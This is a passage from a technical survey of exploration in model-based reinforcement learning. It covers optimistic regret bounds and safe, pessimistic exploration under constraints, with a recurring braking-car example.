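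### The regret argument, line by line

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true dynamics $f$. The regret in episode $n$ is $r_n = J(\pi^*, f) - J(\pi_n, f)$. For a greedy learner, which plans with the mean model $\mu_n$, adding and subtracting the model's predictions gives

$$r_n = \underbrace{J(\pi^*,f) - J(\pi^*,\mu_n)}_{\text{model error on }\pi^*} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*,\mu_n) - J(\pi_n,\mu_n)}_{\text{at most } 0} + \underbrace{J(\pi_n,\mu_n) - J(\pi_n,f)}_{\text{model error on }\pi_n}.$$

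The middle difference cannot be positive because the greedy learner chose $\pi_n$ as the best policy under $\mu_n$. The learner can reduce the model's error on $\pi_n$ because it runs that policy and records the results. But the model's error on $\pi^*$ depends on inputs that the learner may never visit. In the two-route example, the three differences are 0.5, −0.2 and 0, which add up to the loss of 0.3 per trip. The loss comes entirely from the first difference, which is the amount by which the model underrates the better route.

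For an optimistic learner, the error on $\pi^*$ drops out:

1. If the model is well calibrated, the true $f$ belongs to the plausible set $\mathcal{M}_n$.
2. The pair $(\pi^*, f)$ is therefore among the pairs that the learner compares. The learner chose $(\pi_n, \tilde f_n)$, so $J(\pi^*, f) \le J(\pi_n, \tilde f_n)$.
3. Subtracting $J(\pi_n, f)$ from both sides gives $r_n \le J(\pi_n, \tilde f_n) - J(\pi_n, f)$.

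The right-hand side is the gap between the promised and the actual return of the learner's own policy. By the averaged form of the simulation lemma, this gap depends on how much $\tilde f_n$ and $f$ differ along the trajectories that $\pi_n$ follows in the real system. Both functions lie within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the mean, so they differ by at most $2\beta_n\sigma_n$ in each coordinate. With a constant $C_n$ that collects $\beta_n$ and the smoothness of the problem,

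$$r_n \le C_n\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

In episode $n$, the learner collects data at the states and actions in this sum. It can lose a lot of reward only where its error bars are wide, and collecting data there narrows them. Optimism can therefore tolerate covariate shift where reward is concerned, even if the model is badly wrong at new inputs, provided its error bars contain the true values.

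Pacchiano and colleagues explain how much optimism is right by splitting regret in the same way, into the best return minus the predicted return and the predicted return minus the actual return. If the error bars are too narrow, the predicted return can fall below the best return, and the learner can get stuck as a greedy learner would. If they are too wide, they inflate the predicted return, and the learner spends many episodes trying policies that return less than predicted.

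### How information gain bounds the total loss

It remains to show that the error bars shrink fast enough. For a Gaussian process, the information gain has an exact formula,

$$\gamma = \max \tfrac12 \ln\det\big(I + \sigma_w^{-2}K\big),$$

where the maximum runs over all datasets of a given size, $K$ is the kernel matrix and $\sigma_w^2$ the noise variance. The determinant splits into one contribution per measurement, $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma^2/\sigma_w^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the error bar just before that measurement. For a bounded error bar, this logarithm is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$. The squared error bars at visited inputs therefore add up to at most a constant times $\gamma$, with a correction because the learner updates its model only once per episode.

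Suppose, for example, that a learner measures one input repeatedly, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The squared error bar before the $i$-th measurement is $1/i$. These squares add up to about 5.2 over the first 100 measurements and only 9.8 over the first 10,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error bar is at most 0.23 over the first 100 measurements and 0.03 over the first 10,000.

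A smooth kernel extends this to whole regions, because each measurement also narrows the error bars at nearby inputs. For the common squared-exponential kernel, $\gamma$ grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of measurements. If each measurement narrowed the error bar only at its own input, every new input would have a full-width error bar, and the argument would give no useful guarantee.

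Curi (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, states the resulting bound for H-UCRL with its constants:

$$R(N) \le O\Big(L_r\, C^T \beta_N^T\, T^{3/2} \sqrt{N\,\Gamma_N}\Big)$$

$\Gamma_N$ is the largest possible sum of squared error bars over $N$ episodes. For Gaussian processes, the information gain bounds this sum. $L_r$ limits how fast the reward can change, and $C > 1$ combines the smoothness constants of the dynamics, the error bars and the policies. With a squared-exponential kernel, the bound grows more slowly than $N$.

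The dependence on the episode length $T$ is much worse. The optimistic trajectory drifts away from the real one, error bars may be wider where it has drifted, and the proof allows this effect to compound at every step. If the product $C\beta_N$ were only 1.1, an episode of 400 steps would contribute a factor of about $3.6\times 10^{16}$. The theorem establishes that the learner eventually does well but gives no usable estimate of how long this takes. Curi and colleagues describe the exponential factor as a tradeoff for having an algorithm that people can run, because the factor disappears if one knows in advance how fast the value of a state can change.

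A later proof, in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023), avoids the exponential factor when the system's noise is Gaussian. It analyses a related optimistic planner and compares the real and optimistic next states one step at a time, starting each step from the same real state. The noise makes the distributions of these two next states overlap. If their predicted means are a tenth of the noise's standard deviation apart, the overlap is about 96%, so the error has little effect on expected future reward. The resulting bound contains $\beta_N$ where the older proof would give $\beta_N^T$, though the exponent remains for other noise with thin tails.

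### Why the error bars survive self-chosen data

Everything above requires the plausible set to contain the true dynamics, even though the learner chose its own data. The Gaussian process theorem from the opening section guarantees this when $\beta_n$ equals the norm bound $B$ plus a square-root term that grows with the information gain.

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a formula of this form for bandits in their 2017 paper *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, building on a 2011 result for linear models by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári. The formula has two parts because the mean prediction can be wrong for two reasons.

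One source of model error is that the data do not determine the function everywhere. If $f$ has a norm of at most $B$ in the function space of the kernel, this part of the error is at most $B\sigma_n(z)$ at every input $z$. The bound follows from the geometry of the function space, so it holds however the learner selected the training inputs.

The other reason is noise, and here self-chosen data could cause trouble. The simplest case is a model $y_i = \theta x_i + \varepsilon_i$ with one unknown number $\theta$. The noise enters the estimate through the sum $S_n = \sum x_i\varepsilon_i$, and $V_n = \lambda + \sum x_i^2$ measures how much data the learner has, with $\lambda$ a positive constant. If $R$ is the scale of the noise, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

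$$\frac{S_n^2}{V_n} \le 2R^2 \ln\frac{\sqrt{V_n/\lambda}}{\delta} \quad\text{for all } n \text{ at once.}$$

Statisticians call this a *self-normalised* bound because it divides the accumulated noise by the amount of data that produced it. For any fixed number $u$, the quantity $\exp\big(uS_n - u^2R^2(V_n-\lambda)/2\big)$ starts at 1 and never rises on average from one step to the next, because the learner picks $x_n$ before it sees $\varepsilon_n$. The probability that this quantity ever reaches $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. Averaging it over a bell curve of values for $u$ preserves this property and yields the inequality.

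No input distribution appears in the bound, so a shift in the inputs cannot invalidate it. The learner may choose each $x_i$ by any rule based on past outcomes and may stop at any time. The bound therefore still holds for the car from the previous section, which stopped measuring after a long first reading. This freedom requires wider error bars. For 100 readings at one speed, each with an error of +1 m or −1 m, the self-normalised bound with $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=1$ puts the average within 0.33 m of the true value. An ordinary 95% interval would be ±0.20 m, but a learner that rechecked it after every reading would eventually find that it excluded the true value.

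In the Gaussian process version, information gain replaces the logarithm of $\sqrt{V_n/\lambda}$. With $B=2$, two state coordinates and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $\beta_n = 7.4$ for an information gain of 10 and 9.0 for a gain of 20. The multiplier $\beta_n$ grows as data arrive, but much more slowly than $\sigma_n$ shrinks in well-visited regions.

The guarantee extends to inputs without data because it assumes the function's norm is at most $B$. For the kernel $k(z,z') = e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$, such a function can change by at most $B\sqrt{2-2k(z,z')}$ between two inputs, which is about $0.1B$ when they are 0.1 apart. The guarantee also requires the relation between inputs and outputs to stay fixed, since it pools measurements from all episodes. In practice, Curi and colleagues describe $\beta_n$ as a setting that trades exploration against exploitation, and their larger experiments use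 ensembles, which have no such formula for $\beta_n$.

### Tests against greedy planning and posterior sampling

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy planning and with *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling. A posterior-sampling learner draws one model at random from those that fit the data and plans as if it were true, so it explores by chance. In theory it can match the $\sqrt N$ regret of optimism. All three learners were tested on simulated tasks that penalized effort, which discouraged exploration. In the pendulum task, for example, the learner gets no reward until it has swung the pendulum upright, so a small push only incurs a penalty, and doing nothing is better than any slightly more active policy.

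| Simulated task | Real + hallucinated controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 1 + 2 | All succeeded without a penalty; only H-UCRL succeeded at 0.2 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 1 + 4 | At penalty 0.2, H-UCRL succeeded after 5 episodes; posterior sampling succeeded in a single run, after 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 7 + 14 | No clear difference |
| Reaching, with reward only near the goal | 7 + 14 | H-UCRL best, especially at high penalties |
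| Half-Cheetah, a running robot | 6 + 17 | H-UCRL learned fastest at every penalty, including zero |

On the pendulum, greedy planning succeeded only sometimes at a penalty of 0.1. At a penalty of 0.2, the result was the same for two kinds of ensemble and a Gaussian process.

In Curi's pendulum run at penalty 0.2, optimism corrected the model because each failed plan produced measurements where the plan was wrong. In the first episode, the learner collected data only near the bottom, but its optimistic plan reached the top. It tried a similar plan in the second episode and failed. By the fourth, it could swing the pendulum up but not stop it at the top, because it had no data from there. After six episodes, the planned and real trajectories almost matched.

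The poor results of posterior sampling surprised the researchers, so they ran further tests to explain them. Ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each solved the pendulum in only one of five runs at a penalty of 0.1, and none solved it at 0.2. In another test, the researchers saved the ensemble from an H-UCRL run and planned separately with each of its five networks. After one episode, planning with any single network failed to swing the pendulum up, although H-UCRL succeeded with the same five networks.

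The likely reason is that a posterior-sampling learner must draw a model that is favourable along the whole trajectory, while H-UCRL can use the most favourable prediction at every step. Representing every combination of five one-step predictions over ten steps would take $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, networks. This counts against the practical approximations of posterior sampling, not the exact method, which the researchers could not run.

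The experiments also show that optimism is sometimes unnecessary. Greedy planning did as well as H-UCRL when the arm had to reach a target or push an object and the reward increased steadily towards the goal. This is consistent with theory for linear systems with quadratic costs, where greedy planning also has a guarantee. In one pendulum test without a penalty, H-UCRL with a less computationally demanding approximation to a Gaussian process did worse than both rivals. When designing the tasks, the researchers also expected greedy planning to struggle at high penalties. The results therefore support optimism where a learner must incur penalties before discovering a reward, but offer much less support for it as a general improvement.

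### Exploring for information alone

H-UCRL corrects the model only where reward might be high, so a new task can bring the covariate shift back. OPAX, the algorithm of Sukhija and colleagues, ignores reward during exploration and tries to learn the whole system. It rewards the policy for visiting uncertain inputs:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d_x} \ln\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_{n,j}^2(s_t,a_t)}{\sigma_w^2}\Big)\Big]$$

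Half of this sum is an upper bound on the information the episode can provide about the dynamics. The learner does not know which policy would actually reach the uncertain states, so it still needs a hallucinated control $\eta$ to plan optimistically, as if the system will reach the states where it can learn most.

For Gaussian processes with suitable kernels, Sukhija and colleagues prove that the error bar goes to zero at every input that some permitted policy can reach. This is stronger than low regret because it covers the inputs of any later policy, including policies for tasks not yet specified. The drawback is that the learner uses episodes to explore regions that may never matter.

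In simulation, plans made with OPAX's model were about as good as H-UCRL's on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for, and much better on new tasks, such as making the cheetah run backwards. On a robot arm with four movable blocks and 58 state coordinates, OPAX at least matched the best rival methods in picking up, throwing and flipping objects, though over only three runs. Some rivals also sought uncertainty but planned with the mean model, and they usually came close to OPAX. The experiments are therefore good evidence for seeking uncertain inputs but weaker evidence for planning optimistically while doing so.

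### Cheaper substitutes for joint optimism

The main practical objection to UCRL and H-UCRL is that their guarantees require the best combination of policy and model, which is hard to compute. One alternative is an *uncertainty bonus*: the learner keeps its mean model and adds an amount to the reward at inputs where that model is uncertain. In a tabular problem, suppose the estimated and true probabilities differ by at most $w(s,a)$ in $L_1$ distance and each reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. A wrong prediction at one step can then change the expected future reward by at most

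$$b(s,a) = \tfrac12\, w(s,a)\, T R_{\max}.$$

With this bonus, the mean model never underestimates a policy's value, so the regret argument holds with ordinary planning. But the bonus is sized for the most extreme consequences everywhere. With $T=10$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $w=0.2$, the bonus is 1.0, as large as the highest reward for a step. If the possible next states differ in value by only 2, joint optimism would raise the prediction by 0.2.

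More careful bonuses avoid much of this waste. Pacchiano and colleagues list a regret of $\sqrt{TSA\,NT}$ for UCBVI, which adds bonuses to its value estimates. This is better than UCRL's bound by a factor of $\sqrt{ST}$. But UCBVI requires visit counts, which are not available in large continuous problems. Researchers have proved that bonuses and optimism are equivalent for tabular and linear problems, and Curi and colleagues left extending this result to their setting for future work.

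Random noise is another substitute. Pacchiano and colleagues draw several random values for each state and action, add the most favourable one to the estimate, and plan with the result. For rewards, the noise has a standard deviation of twice the error bar's half-width. A single draw then has a 31% chance of landing above the top of the error bar, and the chance that none of 20 draws does is 0.06%. The regret bound for this version of UCRL is worse by a factor of $\sqrt S$, which is ten with 100 states.

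One can also sample the hallucinated control. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) describes a simplification from multi-agent learning that draws several random vectors $\eta$ and keeps the one with the highest return. This loses much of the optimism when the state has many coordinates. With 17 coordinates, a random vector has the right sign in all of them only about once in 131,000 draws.

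Bayrooti and colleagues also object that H-UCRL assumes a known reward function. Their method learns the reward and the next state together, including how they are correlated, so its optimistic predictions pair high rewards only with states that could plausibly produce them. They report results at least as good as existing methods on standard tasks, and much faster learning where rewards were sparse or actions were penalized.

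With neural networks, too much optimism may be a harder problem than too little. Pacchiano and colleagues found that an optimistic learner with an ensemble can rely too heavily on its least accurate networks, since these often make the most attractive predictions. Most of the experience it learns from is then worthless or even harmful. This is the model exploitation described in the previous section, and a real trial corrects it only if the next model is more accurate at the inputs the learner visited. After they made the weakest networks less likely to dominate, their optimistic method matched the leading model-based algorithms on continuous control tasks.

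## Why safety limits need pessimism, and what pessimism costs

An optimistic learner can make up in later episodes for the reward it loses while exploring, but it cannot undo a breach of a safety limit. A policy therefore has to be safe before the learner has any data from it.

The regret argument from the previous section shows where the trouble starts. Suppose the learner is optimistic about cost as well as reward, so it accepts a policy $\pi_n$ whenever some plausible model $\tilde f_n$ keeps the cost within budget. Since $J_c(\pi_n,\tilde f_n)\le d$, the true cost exceeds the budget by at most

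$$J_c(\pi_n,f)-d \;\le\; J_c(\pi_n,f)-J_c(\pi_n,\tilde f_n)\;\le\; C_n\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

This bound on the violation has the same form as the bound on regret. It shrinks as data arrive, so the total violation over many episodes grows slowly. But it is largest at the start, when the error bars are widest, and the argument does not rule out a serious violation in the first episode.

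To keep every episode within the limit, the learner must apply a stricter test:

$$\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi_n,\tilde f)\le d.$$

If the plausible set $\mathcal{M}_n$ contains the true dynamics, the true cost is at most this maximum, so any policy that passes is safe. This is pessimism about cost, and the policies that pass form the certified safe set. But the best safe policy $\pi^*$ may fail the test while the error bars are wide. The optimistic regret argument requires $\pi^*$ to be among the policies the learner compares, so it no longer applies without changes.

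In the braking example, suppose the car knows only that its stopping distance rises by at most $L$ metres for each extra metre per second. It has measured 0.4 m at speed 1 and 1.6 m at speed 2. The distance might hardly rise beyond speed 2, so a learner that is optimistic about cost assumes this and drives at 6. It needs 14.4 m to stop, which is 3.4 m over the limit. With $L=4.5$, this measurement implies that the distance at speed 5 is at least 9.9 m, which could still be within the 11 m limit. The learner therefore tries 5, needs 10 m and stays at that speed. It has found the best safe speed by its second episode, after one violation.

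### Accepting a limited total of violations

Some researchers consider that an acceptable trade. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) adapted UCRL to tabular problems with a budget, calling the algorithm OptCMDP. In each episode, it takes the top of the error bar for every reward and the bottom for every cost. It then searches jointly for a policy and plausible transition probabilities that together give the highest reward within the budget. The algorithm underestimates costs deliberately, to guarantee with high probability that $\pi^*$ passes the budget test in every episode.

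The search is harder than ordinary planning, where a planner can work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state. A budget prevents the planner from choosing each action separately, because how much of the budget the policy can use in one state depends on how much it uses elsewhere. The best policy may also have to randomise. OptCMDP therefore solves a linear program with on the order of $S^2AT$ variables, one for each combination of state, action, next state and step. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, that is 5 million variables.

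In return, Efroni and colleagues bound both the total reward lost and the total violation by about $T^2\sqrt{SMN}$ over $N$ episodes, where $M$ is the number of transitions that can occur. This leaves out logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with $N$. The violation they bound is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[J_c(\pi_n,f)-d\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. A safe episode adds nothing to this sum, however far below the limit it stays. The average violation per episode falls like $1/\sqrt N$.

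### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Few people would solve a linear program with millions of variables in every episode, so most practical algorithms put a price on cost instead. They use a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and look for a policy with a high value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. This is an ordinary planning problem without a budget. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts the price:

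$$\lambda_{n+1}=\big[\lambda_n+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_n)-d)\big]_+.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises after a violation and falls when the policy stays under its budget. A *dual* algorithm finds the best policy for each new multiplier, while a *primal-dual* algorithm only improves the current policy a little, which takes less computation.

Efroni and colleagues analysed optimistic versions of both kinds but obtained a weaker guarantee, because they could bound only the signed sum $\sum_n (J_c(\pi_n,f)-d)$, in which an episode far below the limit offsets one above it. If the braking car alternated between 4 and 6 m/s, its average speed would be 5 m/s, the same as the best safe speed, and its average stopping distance would be 10.4 m. It would have no regret and no violation by the signed measures, although it would overrun the limit by 3.4 m on every second run.

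This can happen even when the learner has a perfect model of the system. Suppose the car's stopping distances are all known, the price starts at 0.25 and the step size is 0.01. At that price, speed 5 scores best, with $5-0.25\times10=2.5$. Each run at 5 leaves 1 m of budget unused, so the price falls by 0.01. After three runs it is 0.22, and speed 6 now scores 2.83 against 2.80 for speed 5. The car drives at 6 and overruns, which raises the price to 0.254, and the car goes back to 5. This cycle repeats indefinitely. The car breaks the limit in about 23% of its runs, while the signed sum of violations stays within a few metres of zero.

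*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first regret bound without error cancellation for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had given one for a dual method that needs much more computation. The 2024 algorithm adds a small reward for keeping the policy random and slightly shrinks the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on constraint violations, at every update. Both changes damp the oscillation, so the policy itself settles, whereas older proofs covered only the average over all episodes. The changes also alter the problem slightly, so they must be made smaller as the planned number of episodes grows.

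The resulting bound on the sum of positive violations grows like $N^{0.93}$, only slightly slower than $N$. Halving the average violation it allows takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times as many under a $\sqrt N$ bound. A bound on this sum also limits the number of bad episodes, because every episode that exceeds the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the sum. If we ignore constants, a $\sqrt N$ bound allows at most 100 of 10,000 episodes to exceed the limit by one unit or more, while the $N^{0.93}$ bound allows about 5,200.

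The simulations are more encouraging than the bound. Müller and colleagues generated random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high reward tended to come with poor safety. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout, and changing its step size affected how fast it oscillated but not how widely. The damped version's oscillations died down. The standard algorithm still scored better on the signed sums, which is good evidence that those sums are the wrong measure for safety. However, Müller and colleagues chose the damping by hand, because the values from their theorem take many episodes to show any benefit.

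Cancellation across episodes is acceptable when the cost is energy or money, because savings in one episode can offset overspending in another. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, study a similar limit, in which the learner's total reward must never fall below a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what a known baseline policy would have earned. Their algorithm runs an optimistic policy only if a pessimistic estimate of the total meets this limit, and otherwise runs the baseline. Suppose the baseline earns 2 per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.1. After nine baseline episodes the learner has 18, which is also the minimum it needs after ten, so it can use the tenth episode to try a policy that might earn nothing. Such a limit works for lost revenue but not for a car collision, because braking early in later episodes cannot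 undo the damage.

### Allowing no violation

Müller and colleagues defend accepting some violations by arguing that a learner without prior knowledge cannot avoid them. Researchers who allow no violations therefore start from a safe policy prior.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume a policy $\pi_0$ with a known cost $c_0$ below the limit $d$. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, inflates the estimated cost $\hat c_n$ of every state and action:

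$$\bar c_n(s,a)=\hat c_n(s,a)+(1+ST)\,\beta_n(s,a).$$

The error bar $\beta_n(s,a)$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. The 1 accounts for errors in the estimated cost. The factor $ST$ accounts for errors in the transitions, since each of the $S$ next-state probabilities may be off by $\beta_n$, and each error can change the later cost by up to $T$. With high probability, a policy that stays within the limit under these inflated costs also stays within it in the real environment.

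At first even $\pi_0$, which is known to be safe, fails this test. The algorithm runs $\pi_0$ until its inflated cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$. By then policies close to $\pi_0$ also pass, and the algorithm starts choosing the certified policy with the highest optimistic reward.

The best safe policy $\pi^*$ may still be excluded, and Liu and colleagues repair the regret argument by mixing policies. Suppose the limit is 10, and the inflated costs are 4 for $\pi_0$ and 16 for $\pi^*$. A policy that follows each with probability one half has an inflated cost of 10, which meets the limit. Its true reward is lower than that of $\pi^*$, but the algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus large enough to make up the difference. The chosen policy's estimated reward, including the bonus, is then at least the true reward of $\pi^*$, as the optimistic argument requires. As the error bars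 shrink, the inflated cost of $\pi^*$ falls, and the mixture can give $\pi^*$ more weight.

The bonus has to be larger when the safe policy leaves less room below the limit, so the regret bound contains the margin $d-c_0$:

$$R(N)\lesssim\frac{T^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AN},$$

with no violation in any episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The sign $\lesssim$ again hides logarithmic factors and terms that grow more slowly.

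Liu and colleagues offer a primal-dual algorithm for the case where a safe policy is known to exist but the policy itself is unknown. Its total violation stays below a constant, however long it runs. The algorithm tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, so unused budget in later episodes offsets early violations. This total is a signed sum, so the objection about cancellation applies to it too.

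### Two doses of optimism: DOPE

OptPess-LP inflates costs severely. With only 3 states and 6 steps, the multiplier $1+ST$ is 19, and the penalty on an action stays above 0.1 per step until the learner has tried it more than 36,000 times. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented the algorithm and found that it fell back on its safe policy for very long stretches and its regret kept growing linearly.

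Their own method, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration (DOPE), is optimistic about the transitions as well as the reward. Bura and colleagues minimise an objective cost. Written for a reward, each episode's problem is

$$(\pi_n,P_n)=\arg\max_{\pi,\;P'\in\mathcal{P}_n} J_{\bar r_n}(\pi,P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\bar c_n}(\pi,P')\le d,$$

$$\bar r_n=\hat r_n+\frac{3T}{d-c_0}\,u_n+\frac{T^2}{d-c_0}\,w_n,\qquad \bar c_n=\hat c_n+u_n+T\,w_n.$$

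$\mathcal{P}_n$ is the set of plausible transition probabilities, $u_n(s,a)$ is the error bar on the estimated reward and cost, and $w_n(s,a)$ is the sum of the error bars on the probabilities of all next states. An action the learner has rarely tried therefore looks both more rewarding and more costly than the data suggest.

The joint search is risky because the same probabilities $P'$ appear in the objective and the constraint, so the search could pick probabilities that make a dangerous policy appear to have a low cost. The penalty $T w_n$ guards against this. Let $e$ be the total penalty the policy is expected to collect under $P_n$. The constraint then keeps the policy's cost under $P_n$ at or below $d-e$, and Bura and colleagues prove that replacing $P_n$ with the true probabilities raises the cost by at most $e$. With a limit of $d=10$ and $e=2$, the policy's cost under $P_n$ is at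 most 8, so its true cost is at most 10.

DOPE also starts by running a known safe policy, for a number of episodes that grows like $S^2AT^4/(d-c_0)^2$. After that the safe policy itself passes the pessimistic test, so the problem above always has a solution. With probability at least $1-5\delta$, no episode breaks the limit, and the regret satisfies

$$R(N)\lesssim\frac{S\,T^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{AN}.$$

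This bound improves on OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$. It is worse than the bound Bura and colleagues list for OptCMDP by a factor of $T/(d-c_0)$, which enters the proofs because every episode must be safe. With episodes of $T=6$ steps, a limit of $d=3$ and a safe policy with cost $c_0=0.6$, the factor is 2.5. If the safe policy's cost were 2.9, the factor would be 60. Learning is therefore slowest when the only known safe policy has a cost close to the limit.

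Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on three small simulated problems, averaging over 20 runs. One has three states in a ring, one is a video stream that should not run out of buffered data but may use a fast connection only half of the time, and one is a shop that orders stock for a week within a cost limit. OptCMDP broke the limit in all three problems, while DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke it. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran its safe policy and then flattened, but OptPess-LP's regret had not flattened by the end. In the stock problem, where DOPE can be compared directly with OptCMDP, OptCMDP had the lower regret.

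These results fit the theory closely and support the claim that DOPE wastes less time than OptPess-LP. They are weaker evidence about real use because the problems are tiny and Bura and colleagues computed each safe policy by solving the true problem with a stricter limit, which requires knowledge that no real learner has. However, when they varied how cautious this policy was, the regret changed only moderately.

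### The braking car under pessimism

The limit in the braking example applies to every run, and the constant $L$ is the only information the car has about untried speeds. If it has measured a distance $D$ at speed $v$, the worst case at a higher speed $v'$ is $D+L(v'-v)$. The pessimistic learner drives at the highest speed whose worst case is within 11 m. The true distance rises by at most 4.4 m between neighbouring speeds, so 4.5 and 5 are both valid values for $L$. With a value below 4.4, the guarantee would no longer hold.

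| | $L=4.5$ | $L=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| First speed (worst case) | 4 (10.6 m) | 3 (6.6 m) |
| Measured distance | 6.4 m | 3.6 m |
| Second speed (worst case) | 5 (10.9 m) | 4 (8.6 m) |
| Measured distance | 10.0 m | 6.4 m |
| Worst case one speed higher | 14.5 m at speed 6 | 11.4 m at speed 5 |
| Final speed | 5 | 4 |

With $L=4.5$, the car reaches the best safe speed in its second episode and correctly goes no faster, since speed 6 is actually unsafe. Its cumulative regret is 1. With $L=5$, the worst case at speed 5 is 0.4 m over the limit, so the car stays at speed 4 forever. Its cumulative regret is 101 after 100 episodes and keeps growing.

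Neither more data nor a cleverer algorithm would help the second car. Its measurement at speed 4 is already exact, so repeating it would not change the worst case at speed 5. A system whose stopping distance at speed 5 is 11.4 m would have produced the same measurements at speeds 1 to 4 and would also satisfy $L=5$. An algorithm that tries speed 5 on the car would therefore also try it on that system, where it would break the limit. Only better prior knowledge can resolve this. If stopping distance were known to be proportional to the square of speed, the car's two existing measurements would be enough to certify speed 5.

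Pessimism thus controls covariate shift as well as safety cost. The learner moves to a new input only when nearby data already limit what can happen there, and $L$ determines how far it can move at once. Unlike an optimistic learner, it can collect data only inside its certified safe set, which may not include the inputs whose uncertainty prevents it from moving further.

### Enlarging the safe set on purpose

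In the table, the certified set grows by itself because the most rewarding certified speed always happens to be the one at its edge. Suppose instead that vibration makes speed 4 unpleasant, so its reward is 1, while every other speed $v$ still earns $v$. With $L=4.5$, speeds 1 to 4 pass the test at the start. The learner picks 3, which earns the most among them, and measures 3.6 m there. The worst case at speed 5 is then 12.6 m, which fails the test, so the learner never leaves speed 3. One run at speed 4 would have lowered that worst case to 10.9 m, and speed 5 would have passed. That run would have earned 2 less than a run at speed 3, but every later episode could have earned 2 more.

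Optimism about reward does not lead the learner to speed 4, because it already knows that the reward there is low. The value of the measurement lies in what it would certify. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause published in 2015, builds this into the choice of experiments. It starts from a few inputs that someone knows to be safe and uses a Gaussian process together with a constant like $L$. In each round it considers two groups of certified inputs:

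- *maximisers*, which might still turn out to be the best certified choice;
- *expanders*, which could certify at least one new input if their measurement turned out as favourable as the error bar allows.

It then measures whichever of these has the widest error bar. The learner is optimistic when it decides which measurement might enlarge the safe set and pessimistic when it decides what to admit. In the vibration example, speed 4 is an expander, so SafeOpt would eventually try it. The enlarged reward bonuses in OptPess-LP and DOPE similarly draw the policy towards actions with wide error bars. Methods for continuous systems, such as *ActSafe*, have to solve the same problem.

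### Safe regions that the learner cannot reach

SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the inputs that a learner can reach by certifying one after another from its starting set, and a better input may lie beyond an unsafe gap. If the car had an extra brake that engaged only at high speed, it could need 17 m to stop from 7 m/s but only 9 m from 8 m/s. The safe speeds would then be 1 to 5 and 8, and the car would do best at 8. The learner would never reach 8, because certifying it from the measurement at 5 requires $10+3L\le 11$. That means $L$ could be at most a third of a metre, but the distance rises by up to 4.4 m between neighbouring speeds.

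When only one quantity can vary, no correct value of $L$ lets the learner cross such a gap. The true cost inside the gap is over the limit, so the worst-case cost there is too, and the worst-case cost on the far side is at least as high. With several quantities to vary, there may be a safe path around the gap. Otherwise the learner needs a second starting point on the far side, perhaps from a simulator or an engineer, or knowledge of the system beyond a bound on its slope.

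The regret bounds of OptPess-LP and DOPE have no such exception and compare the learner with the best of all safe policies. This is possible because a CMDP limits only the expected total cost. If the braking limit applied to the expected distance, the car could choose its speed at random before each run. With $L=5$, the worst case at speed 6 is 21.6 m, so a policy that drives at 6 with probability 0.47 and at 2 otherwise has a worst-case expected distance of 11 m. This policy would pass the pessimistic test before the first episode, and the car would overrun in almost half of its runs.

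The "zero violation" in these theorems therefore refers to an average. That is a reasonable standard for the use of a fast connection, but it is much too weak for collisions unless the budget is so small that even a rare accident would exceed it. A limit on every single run gives real protection, but it may prevent the learner from ever reaching the best safe behaviour.

### How many samples safety requires

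The cost of strict safety does not come only from exploration. Sharan Vaswani, Lin Yang and Csaba Szepesvári showed this in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), where the learner can query a simulator at any state and action without danger. They counted the samples it needs to find a near-optimal policy. If the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, the learner needs about as many samples as it would without any limit. If the final policy must respect the limit exactly, the number grows by a factor of about

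$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2},$$

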